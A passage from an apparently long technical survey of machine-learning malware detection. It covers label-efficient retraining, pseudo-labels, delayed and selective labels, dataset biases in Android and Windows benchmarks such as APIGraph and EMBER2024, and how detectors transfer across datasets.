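The system also caught some malware that every engine missed at first. Of the 1.1 million files, 6,873 had no detections when they first appeared but a malicious final label. With 80 reviews a day, the detector caught 44% of them at an overall FPR of 1% and 32% at 0.1%. At these settings, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 0.2%, respectively, of the 61,213 harmless files that had no detections at first, twice the overall rates. The overall rates are lower because people often resubmit files, and the detector may have already trained on them. On these two groups of files, precision would be about 71% at the 1% setting and 95% at the 0.1% setting.

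### Choosing which files to label

Miller and colleagues' reviewer is an example of active learning, in which an expert labels only the files that seem likely to help the detector most. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train the detector on the files that already have labels.
2. Score the files that arrived during the latest period.
3. Rank them by how useful their labels would probably be.
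4. Have an expert label as many as the budget allows, starting at the top.
5. Add those files to the training set, retrain, and test the detector on the next period.

The most common ranking rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the files closest to the decision boundary. If the boundary is 0.5, four apps score 0.02, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.99, and there is money for one label, the rule picks the app at 0.48. The detector already classifies the first and last apps with high confidence, so their labels would probably improve it little. But malware from a new family can also score 0.02, and this rule wouldn't send it to an expert.

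Miller and colleagues instead chose for review the highest-scoring files that the system had not already labelled malicious. The system would otherwise label these files benign, so a review changes a label only if it finds malware. With this rule and their other changes, the system detected 17 percentage points more malware than with uncertainty sampling, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with the same 80 reviews a day.

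Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared eight selection methods on two collections in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. For Windows, they used 1.5 million files from EMBER, trained on the first month and added labels for some of the files from each later month. For Android, they started with 75,000 labelled apps and added labels for some of the apps from each quarter between January 2020 and June 2022, a total of 137,500 apps, about one in ten of them malicious. They date the initial apps to 2017–2021, which is probably a mistake because it would overlap with the test period.

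The table shows the average share of malware detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. BADGE, the best method overall, selects files to label that would change the model a lot and that differ from one another.

| Labels bought in each period | Android, linear model | Android, random forest | Windows, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no retraining | 74.9% | 71.9% | 56.6% |
| 1%, chosen at random | 72.9% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
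| 1%, chosen by BADGE | 78.6% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 76.6% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| 10%, chosen by BADGE | 83.5% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |

The paper claims that a team can cut manual labelling by up to 90%. On Windows, 10% of the labels brought 94% of the gain from labelling everything. Random selection alone brought 74%, so most of the benefit came from having any recent labels. Careful selection mattered more on Android, where random selection brought only 23% or 37% of the gain, depending on the model. A random sample of Android apps contains little malware. With a 1% budget, a team would label about 138 apps a quarter, and about 14 of them would be malicious.

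Some methods did worse than no retraining. CoreSet, which picks the files least like those already selected, detected 55.7% of Windows malware at a budget of 1%. Minnei and colleagues suggest that small batches can contain too many outliers or too much goodware. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on Windows at budgets of 1% and 2%.

Small differences between the methods don't mean much. Three of the eight use different formulas for uncertainty, but with only two classes all three rank files by how close their scores are to 0.5, so they should give identical results. They did with the linear model, but with the random forest on Android, detection at a 1% budget was 72.5%, 72.3% and 69.5%. Ties and randomness in training can apparently shift a result by three points.

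Labeling 90% fewer files can still leave a lot of work. A tenth of the Windows files is about 6,250 a month, which would occupy roughly 390 analysts at ten hours per file, though one analyst could handle them at 87 seconds per file.

The simulated expert always gives the collection's finished label before the next test period begins. This is especially unrealistic for EMBER, because new malware can take a long time to reach the dataset's threshold of 40 detections. The experiment therefore shows how few labels a detector needs if they are correct and immediate. Late labels would probably lower the detection rates, but the relative saving may remain, since a team that labels everything would have to wait too.

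Minnei and colleagues' baseline is also unusual. A team that can't afford experts would normally still have free engine verdicts and could retrain on those, as Miller and colleagues did; their detector reached 72% without any reviews. The value of expert labels is therefore what they add to the free ones, which Minnei and colleagues didn't measure.

### Letting the detector label its own files

A pseudo-label requires no human analyst because the detector assigns it. After scoring the new files, the detector labels the ones it is most confident about, adds them to its training set and retrains. With a single confidence threshold of 0.95, for example, it labels a file malicious if the score is at least 0.95 and benign if the score is at most 0.05. It leaves files with scores in between unlabeled.

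A single confidence threshold favours the larger class. Suppose 10,000 new apps arrive, of which 1,000 are malicious. The detector was trained on far more benign apps than malicious ones, so it confidently and correctly labels 8,000 of the 9,000 benign apps but only 300 of the malicious ones. Another 100 malicious apps are so unlike the training data that they score below 0.05, and the detector labels them benign. It would then add 8,100 apps to its training set as benign and 300 as malicious. Malware would make up 3.6% of the new labels instead of 10%, and training on the 100 mislabelled apps would make the detector more likely to classify similar malware as benign.

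Class-specific thresholds make it easier for a file to count as malicious and harder for it to count as benign. If the malicious threshold drops to 0.80, the detector might correctly label 600 malicious apps but also mislabel 90 harmless ones as malicious. If the benign threshold drops to 0.01, it might label only 5,000 apps benign. About 12% of the new labels would then be malicious, close to the true share. But the detector would also train on 90 harmless apps labeled as malware, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants an FPR below 1%.

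In Minnei and colleagues' tests, retraining only on pseudo-labels, which the detector assigns itself, was worse than not retraining. On Windows, a detector that never retrained caught 56.6% of malware. With a single threshold, this fell to 52.1% when the detector labelled a tenth of the new files and to 48.1% when it labelled 80%. With class-specific thresholds, the figures were 50.8% and 48.3%. For the linear model on Android, class-specific thresholds lowered detection from 74.9% to 65.3% at the largest budget, while a single threshold lowered it only to 73.9%. Minnei and colleagues think this is because the scores of malicious and harmless apps overlapped, so the more lenient threshold for malicious labels let in too many wrong ones. Class-specific thresholds hurt the random forest less, but it still didn't beat the version without retraining.

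These results make sense because the detector is most likely to be wrong about files that differ from its training data. When it is confident in a wrong label, pseudo-labelling adds that label to the training data for the next round.

Pseudo-labels did help when an expert first labelled a few selected files and the detector retrained on them before labelling any others. This combined method improved on expert labels alone mainly when the expert labelled less than about 2% of the new files. When the expert labelled more, the extra gain was small, and wrong pseudo-labels could cancel it. For their main comparison, Minnei and colleagues used the test results to choose the better of two kinds of threshold and the best of several pseudo-label budgets. The gain would probably be smaller for a team that had to choose these settings in advance.

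Other researchers have tried to improve the confidence rule. ADAPT, a 2025 method, adjusts its confidence thresholds as it trains. Minnei and colleagues warn that earlier studies of such methods often compared detectors with different model designs and label budgets, which makes their rankings hard to trust.

They also propose a score to explain why some retraining methods work better than others. It is the number of features that stay typical of the same class from the training files to the next period, minus the number that don't. The score's correlation with F1 was 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows. A team can't use it as an early warning, though, because calculating it requires labels for the new files.

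### Wrong labels and late corrections

*SEED* pairs each unlabelled file with a similar labelled one and trains the model to treat the two alike. It rejects files for which it finds no close match. Its tests started with labels for 20% of the training files in the early months, and an analyst then labelled between 50 and 250 files in each later month. *SEED* assumes, based on earlier work, that an analyst can review about 80 files a day. At that rate, the labelling would take one person from less than a day to about three days each month.

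At first, SEED picked the files least like any labelled ones, but most of these turned out to be harmless, and training on them made the detector worse at finding malware. SEED therefore now picks half the files to be labelled from those closest to known malware and half from those closest to known goodware. This gave better results, but the analyst rarely sees a program unlike anything in the collection.

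The scores below are averages of the area under the precision–recall curve for malware in the later months:

| Labels per month | BODMAS (Windows, 7 months) | AndroZoo (Android, 24 months) | APIGraph (Android, 35 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 150 | 0.782 | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| 200 | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.938 |
| 250 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.944 |

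Using five times as many labels raised the score by about 0.03 to 0.04 on the two Android collections and barely changed it on BODMAS. Each figure is an average of only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.06 on BODMAS, so small differences there mean little. At 100 labels a month, SEED beat an earlier method, HCL, on BODMAS (0.810 against 0.613) and AndroZoo (0.855 against 0.780) when both had only 20% of the early labels. HCL did slightly better on APIGraph (0.948 against 0.930).

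These tests assume that the analyst is always right and answers at once, like the simulated expert in Minnei and colleagues' study. SEED separately tests the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping between 10% and 80% of them. On AndroZoo, with labels for 5% of the early files, the score fell from 0.83 with 10% of labels flipped to 0.56 with 40% and 0.19 with 80%. On APIGraph it fell from 0.84 to 0.08, about what a detector would get by ranking apps at random. The highest error rates aren't realistic, because labels that are wrong more than half the time would be more accurate if they were all reversed.

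Random flips also differ from the mistakes that engines make. In a random sample with nine benign apps for every malicious one, flipping labels produces nine benign apps labelled malicious for each malicious app labelled benign. Miller and colleagues found that most errors in early engine labels are malware labelled benign.

SEED then replaced the wrong labels with correct ones after one, three or eleven months and retrained. On AndroZoo, with 40% of labels flipped, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.87 or 0.88, whatever the delay. The scores presumably describe a detector that retrained after the corrections had arrived, because SEED also reports a full recovery with the eleven-month delay on BODMAS, which has only seven test months. They show that the detector can recover from wrong labels, but a long delay would still leave users with the weaker detector until the corrections arrived.

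### When analysts review only the alarms

A company may also get labels only for files that raise alarms, because analysts normally investigate those and ignore the rest. This is called selective feedback, and it hides the malware that the detector misses.

Suppose a detector scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malware. It flags 10,000 files, and 800 of the alarms are correct. Analysts who review every alarm will find a precision of 8%. They can also estimate the false positive rate at about 0.9%, since nearly all the other files must be harmless. But they can't calculate the true positive rate, because they don't know that the detector missed 200 malicious files. If they count only the malware they know about, they will get a rate of 100% instead of the actual 80%.

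The analysts would have the same problem if the detector got worse. Suppose that next month it catches only 400 of 1,000 malicious files and raises as many false alarms as before. Precision falls to about 4%, and the apparent detection rate is again 100%. The analysts would see the same numbers if the detector worked as well as before and half as much malware had arrived.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes such cases by how long each item's label takes to arrive and whether anyone will ever provide one. If the delay doesn't depend on the model or on the item's true class, the labelled items give an accurate but outdated picture. If the model's decisions determine which items get labels, the picture is biased, and waiting doesn't fix it. The paper's main example is lending, where a bank learns whether the customers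 it accepts repay their loans but never finds out about those it rejects. Malware detection has the reverse problem, because the files that the detector accepts are the ones nobody checks.

The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged files as well. In the example, 200 of the 990,000 unflagged files are malware. A random audit of 10,000 would find about two of them, with a 13% chance of finding none. If it found exactly two, the team would estimate 198 misses and a detection rate of 80%, both almost exactly right. But with only two misses found, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 53% to 97%. To find 100 of the misses, the team would have to audit half of the unflagged files.

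The audit also doubles the number of reviews, and even a careful reviewer's mistakes could badly distort its estimate. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1% of harmless files as malicious would report about 100 malicious files in the audit when there are really two. The team would then estimate some 10,000 misses and a detection rate of 7%. Every file that the audit flags would therefore need a second, more thorough analysis.

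A team can get more from the same budget by auditing high-scoring files more often, as long as every file has some chance of selection and the team corrects for the different chances. Suppose 150 of the 200 misses are among the 40,000 unflagged files with the highest scores. Auditing 8,000 of those files would find about 30 misses, and multiplying by five would give a fairly good estimate of 150. The other 2,000 reviews would sample the remaining 950,000 files, which contain 50 misses, and would most likely find none. If they did find one, the estimate would count it as 475 misses. The team would therefore still learn little about malware to which the detector gives very low scores.

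Prati and de Faria also suggest using the detector's own probabilities for files without labels. If an unflagged file has a 30% chance of being malicious, it counts as 0.3 of a miss until its label arrives. In the example, if the average probability among the 990,000 unflagged files is 0.0002, the estimate is 198 misses. If the detector instead gives an average of 0.0004, the estimate doubles to 396 and the estimated detection rate drops from 80% to 67%. The estimate therefore depends on very small probabilities being accurate, and a team can check them only by labelling unflagged files. Prati and de Faria acknowledge that nobody can validate the correction without audits. In their tests, which used no malware files, the correction recovered the true positive rate in some real settings but only partly corrected precision, FPR and F1.

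The correction also works less well when one kind of item gets its label sooner than others. Malware labeled early is often a variant of a known family, so it is probably the easiest to detect. A detection rate based on those labels would be too high until the remaining labels arrived.

Even with complete and immediate labels, a decline in a detector's performance is hard to notice when malware is rare. Prati and de Faria simulated a sudden 20-point fall in the true positive rate. Their monitor detected the fall 19% of the time when about 25 positive items arrived after it, and 85% of the time when about 250 did. An audit that finds two malicious files a month would be of little use for detecting such a fall.

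Later antivirus detections and customers' reports provide some labels for unflagged files without an audit. A company can rescan old files after several months, as Miller and colleagues did, and count the malicious ones its detector missed. This count excludes malware that no other product has found, and it describes the detector as it was months earlier.

Labels from active learning can't replace a random audit, because the selection rule picks files for their value in training. If Miller and colleagues' reviewer found malware in half of the files it judged, that rate would be a poor guide to the rest, which the detector had given lower scores. A team that can review 80 files a day would therefore have to choose some of them at random, even though most of those would turn out to be harmless.

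## Audits of datasets and tests across them

APIGraph and Transcendent are two collections of Android apps. Both follow TESSERACT's rules on dates and class ratio, and both cover 2014 to 2018, so a detector ought to score about the same on either. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on both, and all five did much better on APIGraph. The table shows each detector's average AUT, based on F1, when it trained on one year's apps and then judged the next year's:

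| Detector | What it uses | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Permissions, function calls, web addresses | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | The same features in a neural network | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | A graph of which functions call which | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | Permissions and sensitive functions in a neural network | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | Drebin's features, with family names as extra guidance in training | 0.91 | 0.72 |

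The Transcendent dataset is presumably the one on which Kan and colleagues tested Drebin, since both have the same number of apps and the same number of malicious ones. If Kan and colleagues had used the APIGraph dataset instead, Drebin's performance would probably have seemed to decline much less over time.

The malware also changes at different speeds in the two datasets. In Transcendent, new families steadily replace the ones from 2014, while APIGraph shows no clear trend. Both cover the same years, so the difference must come from how the two teams chose their apps.

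### Five choices that change a dataset

Transcendent dated each app by the creation date stored in its code file, which attackers can easily alter and which newer Android developer tools remove by default. APIGraph used the day someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues rebuilt Transcendent's dataset twice using the original procedure, once from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and once from the 2025 version. In the 2025 rebuild, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families that were already in the 2014 training data. Chow and colleagues attribute this to old malware that reappears years later with its old creation date.

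One study compared several dates for 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. On a scale where 1 means that exactly the same apps fall into each month, VirusTotal's dates agreed with Google Play's upload dates at only 0.13 to 0.23. AndroZoo's collection dates agreed more closely, at 0.24 to 0.76. The study recommends using the date on which a market published the app. That works for Google Play, but Windows programs have no central market to record such a date. The experiments don't show how much the choice of date changes a detector's score.

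The years chosen for training and testing can change which detector scores highest. On the Transcendent dataset, MalScan had the lowest AUT of the five detectors (0.42) when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but the highest (0.83) when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck, and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several splits. Even four splits are too few to rank detectors with similar scores. Drebin beat DeepDrebin by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08 in three splits and lost by 0.02 in the other, so its higher average depends mostly on one year.

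App markets had the largest measured effect. Chow and colleagues collected 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from other markets, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps from each source. Every training set was half malware, and malware made up 10% of every test set. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
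| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | The same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | The reverse arrangement | 0.082 | 0.076 |

A program that labelled every app malicious would score 0.18 on these tests. The detectors in the last row scored lower because they had learned to recognise the market. Relying on the market also produced the highest scores in the table when the test set had the same flaw. Dates were not taken into account in the experiment, so even the scores within one market are probably too high.

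APIGraph's goodware and malware come largely from different sources. Nearly all its goodware appears on Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, an archive of malicious files, and only 10% from Google Play. Transcendent is better but still uneven, with 95% of its goodware and 49% of its malware on Google Play.

A team can easily take its harmless and malicious apps from different markets by accident. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found that about 80% of AndroZoo's apps come from Google Play, but that an app flagged by at least ten engines has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. They trained Drebin on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones. Drebin detected 96.4% of the malware when it came from Chinese markets, but only 84.6% when it came from Google Play. Accuracy fell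 only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which hid most of the change. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app.

The vote threshold accounts for little of the gap between HCC's scores on APIGraph and Transcendent. APIGraph required 15 votes to count an app as malware and Transcendent required 4, which could well make APIGraph's malware easier to detect. Chow and colleagues rebuilt both collections with other thresholds and tested HCC on them over the full period. Lowering APIGraph's threshold to 4 changed the AUT from 0.84 to 0.83, and raising Transcendent's to 15 changed it from 0.46 to 0.50. Neither change was statistically significant.

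A threshold of 2 had a clearer effect on APIGraph, lowering the AUT to 0.77 overall and from 0.84 to 0.68 in the last 18 months. The lower score could mean that the added malware is harder to detect or that more of the labels are wrong, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 because higher ones discard so many apps. A threshold of 4 drops more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that any engine flags. Salem's results on hand-labelled apps, however, favoured thresholds of 3 to 6.

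Dataset size can't explain the gap, since APIGraph has 241,611 apps from the shared years and Transcendent 259,230. Chow and colleagues studied it because neither team had justified its choice. They sampled Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 in three ways:

| Sampling method | Malware | Goodware | Drebin AUT | HCC AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all apps | 206 | 26,741 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
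| A statistically sufficient number from each class | 19,645 | 26,946 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| The same amount of malware, with nine times as much goodware | 19,645 | 176,805 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The class ratio changes along with the size, so these scores don't isolate the effect of size. The last two rows have the same amount of malware, but its share of the apps drops from 42% to 10%, which would lower F1 even for an unchanged detector. Even a random sample of almost 27,000 apps can contain too little malware to train any detector.

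The last row describes HYPERCUBE, a dataset built to follow the recommendations on dates, markets, votes and size. HCC averaged 0.46 on it, about half of what it averaged on APIGraph. Some of that difference may be because the malware was different in the later years.

The most likely main reason for the high scores on APIGraph is that its malware and goodware come from different places. But Chow and colleagues didn't rebuild the dataset from a single market, so they can't say how much of the gap would remain if they did.

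### How often researchers make these mistakes

Chow and colleagues then reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets. By their count, 40 of these (95%) break at least three of the five recommendations. For 33 datasets, the builders ignored the type of timestamp when sampling, and more than half of the datasets mixed sources. Only seven teams tried more than one split in time. Seventeen datasets passed the statistical test for size, but none of the papers explained the chosen size.

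The 95% doesn't measure how many results are wrong, because some of the breaches are harmless. For example, a dataset with hand-made labels fails the rule on votes because it doesn't use a threshold of 2, but its labels may be better than any threshold could provide. Most of these teams also couldn't have known the recommendations. In places, the grading was lenient. A team passed the timestamp rule by stating which timestamp it had used for sampling and testing, even if it was the unreliable creation date.

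Arp and colleagues looked for a broader set of mistakes in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Six of the papers were about malware detection, including the original Drebin paper, which Arp himself had led. Two reviewers read each paper and a third helped to settle disagreements. In a later version of the study, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, give the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present:

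| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The paper doesn't discuss practical limits | 47% |
| Unsuitable measures | The chosen metric hides errors that matter in use | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns a shortcut, such as an app's market | 20% |
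| Unsuitable baseline | The comparison leaves out simple or established methods | 20% |
| Unsuitable threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Wrong or unstable labels | The researchers don't deal with label errors | 10% |
| Biased parameter choice | The settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

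These figures are conservative because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and counted partly corrected problems separately. With partly corrected problems included, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Every paper had three or more pitfalls, at least in part, and the papers discussed only 22% of the pitfall instances.

The reviewers agreed well with one another, scoring 0.832 where 1 is perfect agreement, but the papers' own authors agreed less with the findings. Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 of these authors, and the 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the problems. The papers date from the decade before 2020 and most are about other security topics, so the survey is weak evidence about malware papers today.

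### A newer benchmark and its hardest files

EMBER2024 avoids several of these problems. Each day from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, Joyce and colleagues identified files new to VirusTotal. They fetched the verdicts within 24 hours and again at least 90 days later, and made sure every apparently harmless file had been rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labelled a file malicious if at least five engines flagged it, counting only engines with no known business or data-sharing ties to one another. They labelled it benign if no engine flagged it, and discarded the rest.

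They drew 50,500 files a week from what remained, half of them malicious and half benign, with a fixed quota for each of six file types. They skipped near-copies of files already chosen that week.

Discarding the uncertain files makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Arp and colleagues advise against removing such files from test data, since a deployed detector would have to judge them too. The test period, the last twelve of the 64 weeks, began on 22 September 2024. Because of the long wait for labels, training files that first appeared after late June, about a quarter of the training set, got their final labels after that date. A detector trained on them may therefore benefit from labels that didn't yet exist when the test period began, as in the experiment by Miller and colleagues, though probably by a different amount.

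The 3.2 million files include a separate "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged at first but at least five unrelated engines flagged later. Joyce and colleagues mixed these with the benign files from the ordinary test set. The table gives results for detectors that each trained on a single file type:

| File type | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, challenge test | Malware in challenge test | Area under precision–recall curve, challenge test |
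|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 0.998 | 0.969 | 1.8% | 0.66 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 0.999 | 0.950 | 1.3% | 0.47 |
| Windows, .NET | 0.998 | 0.987 | 2.6% | 0.85 |
| Android | 0.987 | 0.910 | 1.1% | 0.24 |
| Linux | 0.993 | 0.931 | 11.4% | 0.60 |
| PDF | 0.991 | 0.907 | 11.8% | 0.78 |

For the detector trained on all six types, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test to 0.572 on the challenge test. Part of this drop reflects the share of malware, which was 50% in the ordinary test and only 2% in the challenge test. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that share, fell from 0.997 to 0.954, so the challenge files were also much harder to classify. A random malicious file scored below a random harmless one about 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time in the challenge test, roughly fifteen times as often.

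The precision–recall figures for different file types aren't comparable either, because they depend on how common malware is in each test. Malware was about nine times as common in the PDF test as in the 64-bit Windows test, and the PDF figure was higher (0.78 against 0.47) even though PDFs were harder by AUC. On the Android challenge files, the detector trained on every file type reached 0.76 and the Android specialist 0.24, although the specialist had the higher AUC. That test had only 256 malicious apps, so the specialist could have got this result by giving very high scores to a few hundred harmless apps.

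Real evasive malware is probably even harder to detect than the challenge files. Those files come from all 64 weeks, so most appeared during the training period. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies of each file only from the same week, so the detector may have trained on labelled relatives that weren't available when the file first appeared. The challenge set also leaves out malware that the engines never detected.

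### Imbalance among malware families

EMBER2024's main collection has equal amounts of malware and goodware, but the malware is unevenly divided among families. The twelve largest families have about 46,000 files each on average. The 3,124 families with five files or fewer contain at most 15,620 files in total, or 1% of the malware, so a detector could miss all of these files and lose only about one percentage point of true-positive rate (TPR).

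Models that identify a malware sample's family do worse on small families. A classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on 2,358 families was right 68% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.67 with families weighted by size, but 0.44 with all families weighted equally.

The detector did better on malware families missing from its training set than on the challenge files. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.899 for the new families and 0.572 for the challenge files, although malware was more than twice as common in the challenge test. Files that evade every antivirus engine may have fewer familiar features than files from a new family.

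In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on a more even mix of families helps detectors. They wanted 1,000 families with 100 files each. They found 780 in more than 44 million VirusTotal reports, and had 670 after removing files that they couldn't analyse or that did nothing in the sandbox. They trained one group of detectors on about 25 files from each of these families and another group on a skewed selection, in which 29% of the families had a single file. That skew imitates MOTIF, the collection with expert-derived labels.

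They then tried the detectors on malware from about 1,500 new families and on files that had only generic names from the antivirus engines. These tests contained only malware, so the figures in the last two columns are detection rates:

| Features | Training families | F1 on its own test | Generic names, detected | New families, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Even | 0.957 | 94.3% | 81.5% |
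| Static | Skewed | 0.961 | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| Behavioural | Even | 0.926 | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Behavioural | Skewed | 0.921 | 32.8% | 85.5% |
| Both | Even | 0.948 | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Both | Skewed | 0.940 | 75.8% | 63.7% |

The two kinds of training set look equally good on the ordinary test, but the skewed set was worse on other malware in every case, sometimes by a wide margin. Behavioural features beat static ones on new families, although they did worse on the ordinary test.

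The skew may be only part of the cause. Both training sets had the same number of harmless files, but the skewed set had only 4,821 malicious files, compared with 16,611 in the even one. Malware therefore made up 22% of the skewed set and 50% of the even one, and a smaller share of malware by itself makes a detector raise fewer alarms. A fairer comparison would have kept the amount of malware the same and set both detectors to the same FPR. More varied training data did seem to help, however. When Dambra and colleagues increased the number of families in an even training set, detection of new families improved with both static and behavioural features.

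### Training on one collection and testing on another

Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, tested detectors directly on other teams' data. They trained on two Windows collections, EMBER from 2018 and BODMAS from 2019–2020, and used four others as outside tests. This was possible because all six describe a program with the same 2,381 numbers. The table follows their best detector on the original data, a pair of gradient-boosted models that use 384 of those numbers:

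| Test collection | F1 | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back files from EMBER and BODMAS | 98.3% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM, malware found in use in 2022 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO, tools made for simulated attacks | 92.3% | 97.7% | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M, general collection from 2017–2019 | 83.5% | 94.9% | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS, disguised programs from 2022 | 83.7% | 55.0% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

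The detector transferred well to TRITIUM and badly to SOREL-20M. Vieira and colleagues partly blame change over time, but the dates they give are evidence against this. SOREL-20M is no newer than the training data, while TRITIUM is about two years newer. SOREL-20M isn't unusually hard either, since detectors trained on it catch more than 90% of its malware at an FPR of 0.1%. The two collections must differ in some other way, perhaps in where their files came from.

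F1 is a poor measure of the result on ERMDS. The larger class makes up 72% of the dataset, so a program that assigned every file to it would have an F1 of 83.5% if that class counted as positive. The detector's F1 of 83.7% is barely higher, and its AUC of 55% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The figures at an FPR of 0.1% also need care. INFERNO has only 1,432 harmless files, so this rate allows only one false alarm, and one unusual program could change the TPR a great deal. The thresholds also seem to have been chosen on each test collection, which a user couldn't do in advance.

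When Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training data, a detector of the same type caught 6.0% of SOREL-20M's malware at an FPR of 1%, down from 35.5%. It still caught 96.9% of the malware in held-out files from the new mixture, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the drop. In *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026), Help Net Security interprets this as a sign that training for one threat can make a detector miss others. That could be true, but ERMDS also added harmless files from a new source, so its disguised malware may not have caused the drop.

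Dambra and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a family's files that used a known disguising tool and how well static detectors recognised the family. This seems to conflict with the ERMDS result, but their detectors had trained on files disguised with the same common tools, while the detector in the table had not trained on ERMDS, a dataset built to test detectors against several kinds of disguise.

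### Why other teams can't simply repeat a test

Researchers often can't get the files. Joyce and colleagues say they can't legally distribute benign programs, and they haven't released the malicious ones either. They publish hashes, labels and features, along with code that anyone with a VirusTotal access key can use to download the originals. A commercial feed of malware may cost more than an independent researcher can afford. Even subscribers have only seven days to download a file from VirusTotal's live feed, according to Dambra and colleagues.

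Companies with better data have other reasons to keep it private. CrowdStrike, which worked on the dataset with Joyce and colleagues, cites customers' privacy and the need to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers.

Researchers can train a new model on published features, but they can't use them to run a program in a sandbox, invent a new feature or check a doubtful label by reading the code. Published features also go out of date. The older EMBER software depends on old versions of other programs and has become hard to install. EMBER2024 uses a different set of features, so to test a detector trained on the older collections against it, researchers have to obtain the original EMBER2024 files and extract the older features from them.

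A list of hashes fixes which files are in a dataset, but someone who fetches the labels again may get different ones. Dambra and colleagues collected 239,417 malicious files and rechecked their family names 54 days after collection ended. The name had changed for 9.7% of the files, enough to alter which files count as belonging to new families in a rebuilt test.

Chow and colleagues' careful reconstruction of APIGraph differed from the original in one of the five choices they were studying. They couldn't obtain VirusTotal's first-submission date for every app, so they used creation dates instead. Joyce and colleagues publish each file's label and the date of its last scan, which at least lets other teams use the same labels.

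### What a shared benchmark is good for

A shared benchmark lets researchers compare methods on the same files, labels and split, so a difference in scores can't be due to one detector having an easier dataset. The original EMBER has more than 600 citations, and without it many of the teams that cited it would probably have had to compare results from private collections.

Rankings can also change less than scores do from one dataset to another. HCC, Drebin and DeepDrebin were the three best detectors on APIGraph, Transcendent and HYPERCUBE, although HCC's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 to 0.46. The order within the top three changed, as did the order of the other two detectors, so small leads don't transfer reliably. The ranking can also depend on which market the apps come from. MalScan beat all three when every app came from Google Play and the test ignored dates.

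Comparing methods under equal conditions also makes it easy to check whether a complicated one is worth the added complexity. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, present evidence that academic malware benchmarks often overvalue complex models. One of their simple baselines, 1R, uses only one feature. They also found dominant features that bias classification across datasets. If one feature is enough for a high score, the score may reflect how the benchmark's builders collected the files.

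A benchmark becomes less useful as detectors approach a perfect score. An AUC of 0.997 on the ordinary EMBER2024 test leaves little room to tell good detectors apart, whereas the dataset's challenge set can show differences with only a few thousand malicious files. Arp and colleagues point out that repeated use is also a problem, because researchers learn the characteristics of a public dataset and start to build that knowledge into their methods, even if they never train on the test files. Arp and colleagues recommend adding a test on more recent data.

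## What detectors achieve on real computers

Even a newer collection would show little about how a detector performs on the files it receives on real computers. To measure that, Kaya and colleagues obtained one antivirus vendor's recordings of about a million program runs on its customers' Windows computers between January and July 2018. The recordings help explain why behavioural detectors that do well in sandboxes catch at most about half of the malware on users' computers.

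### A million recorded runs

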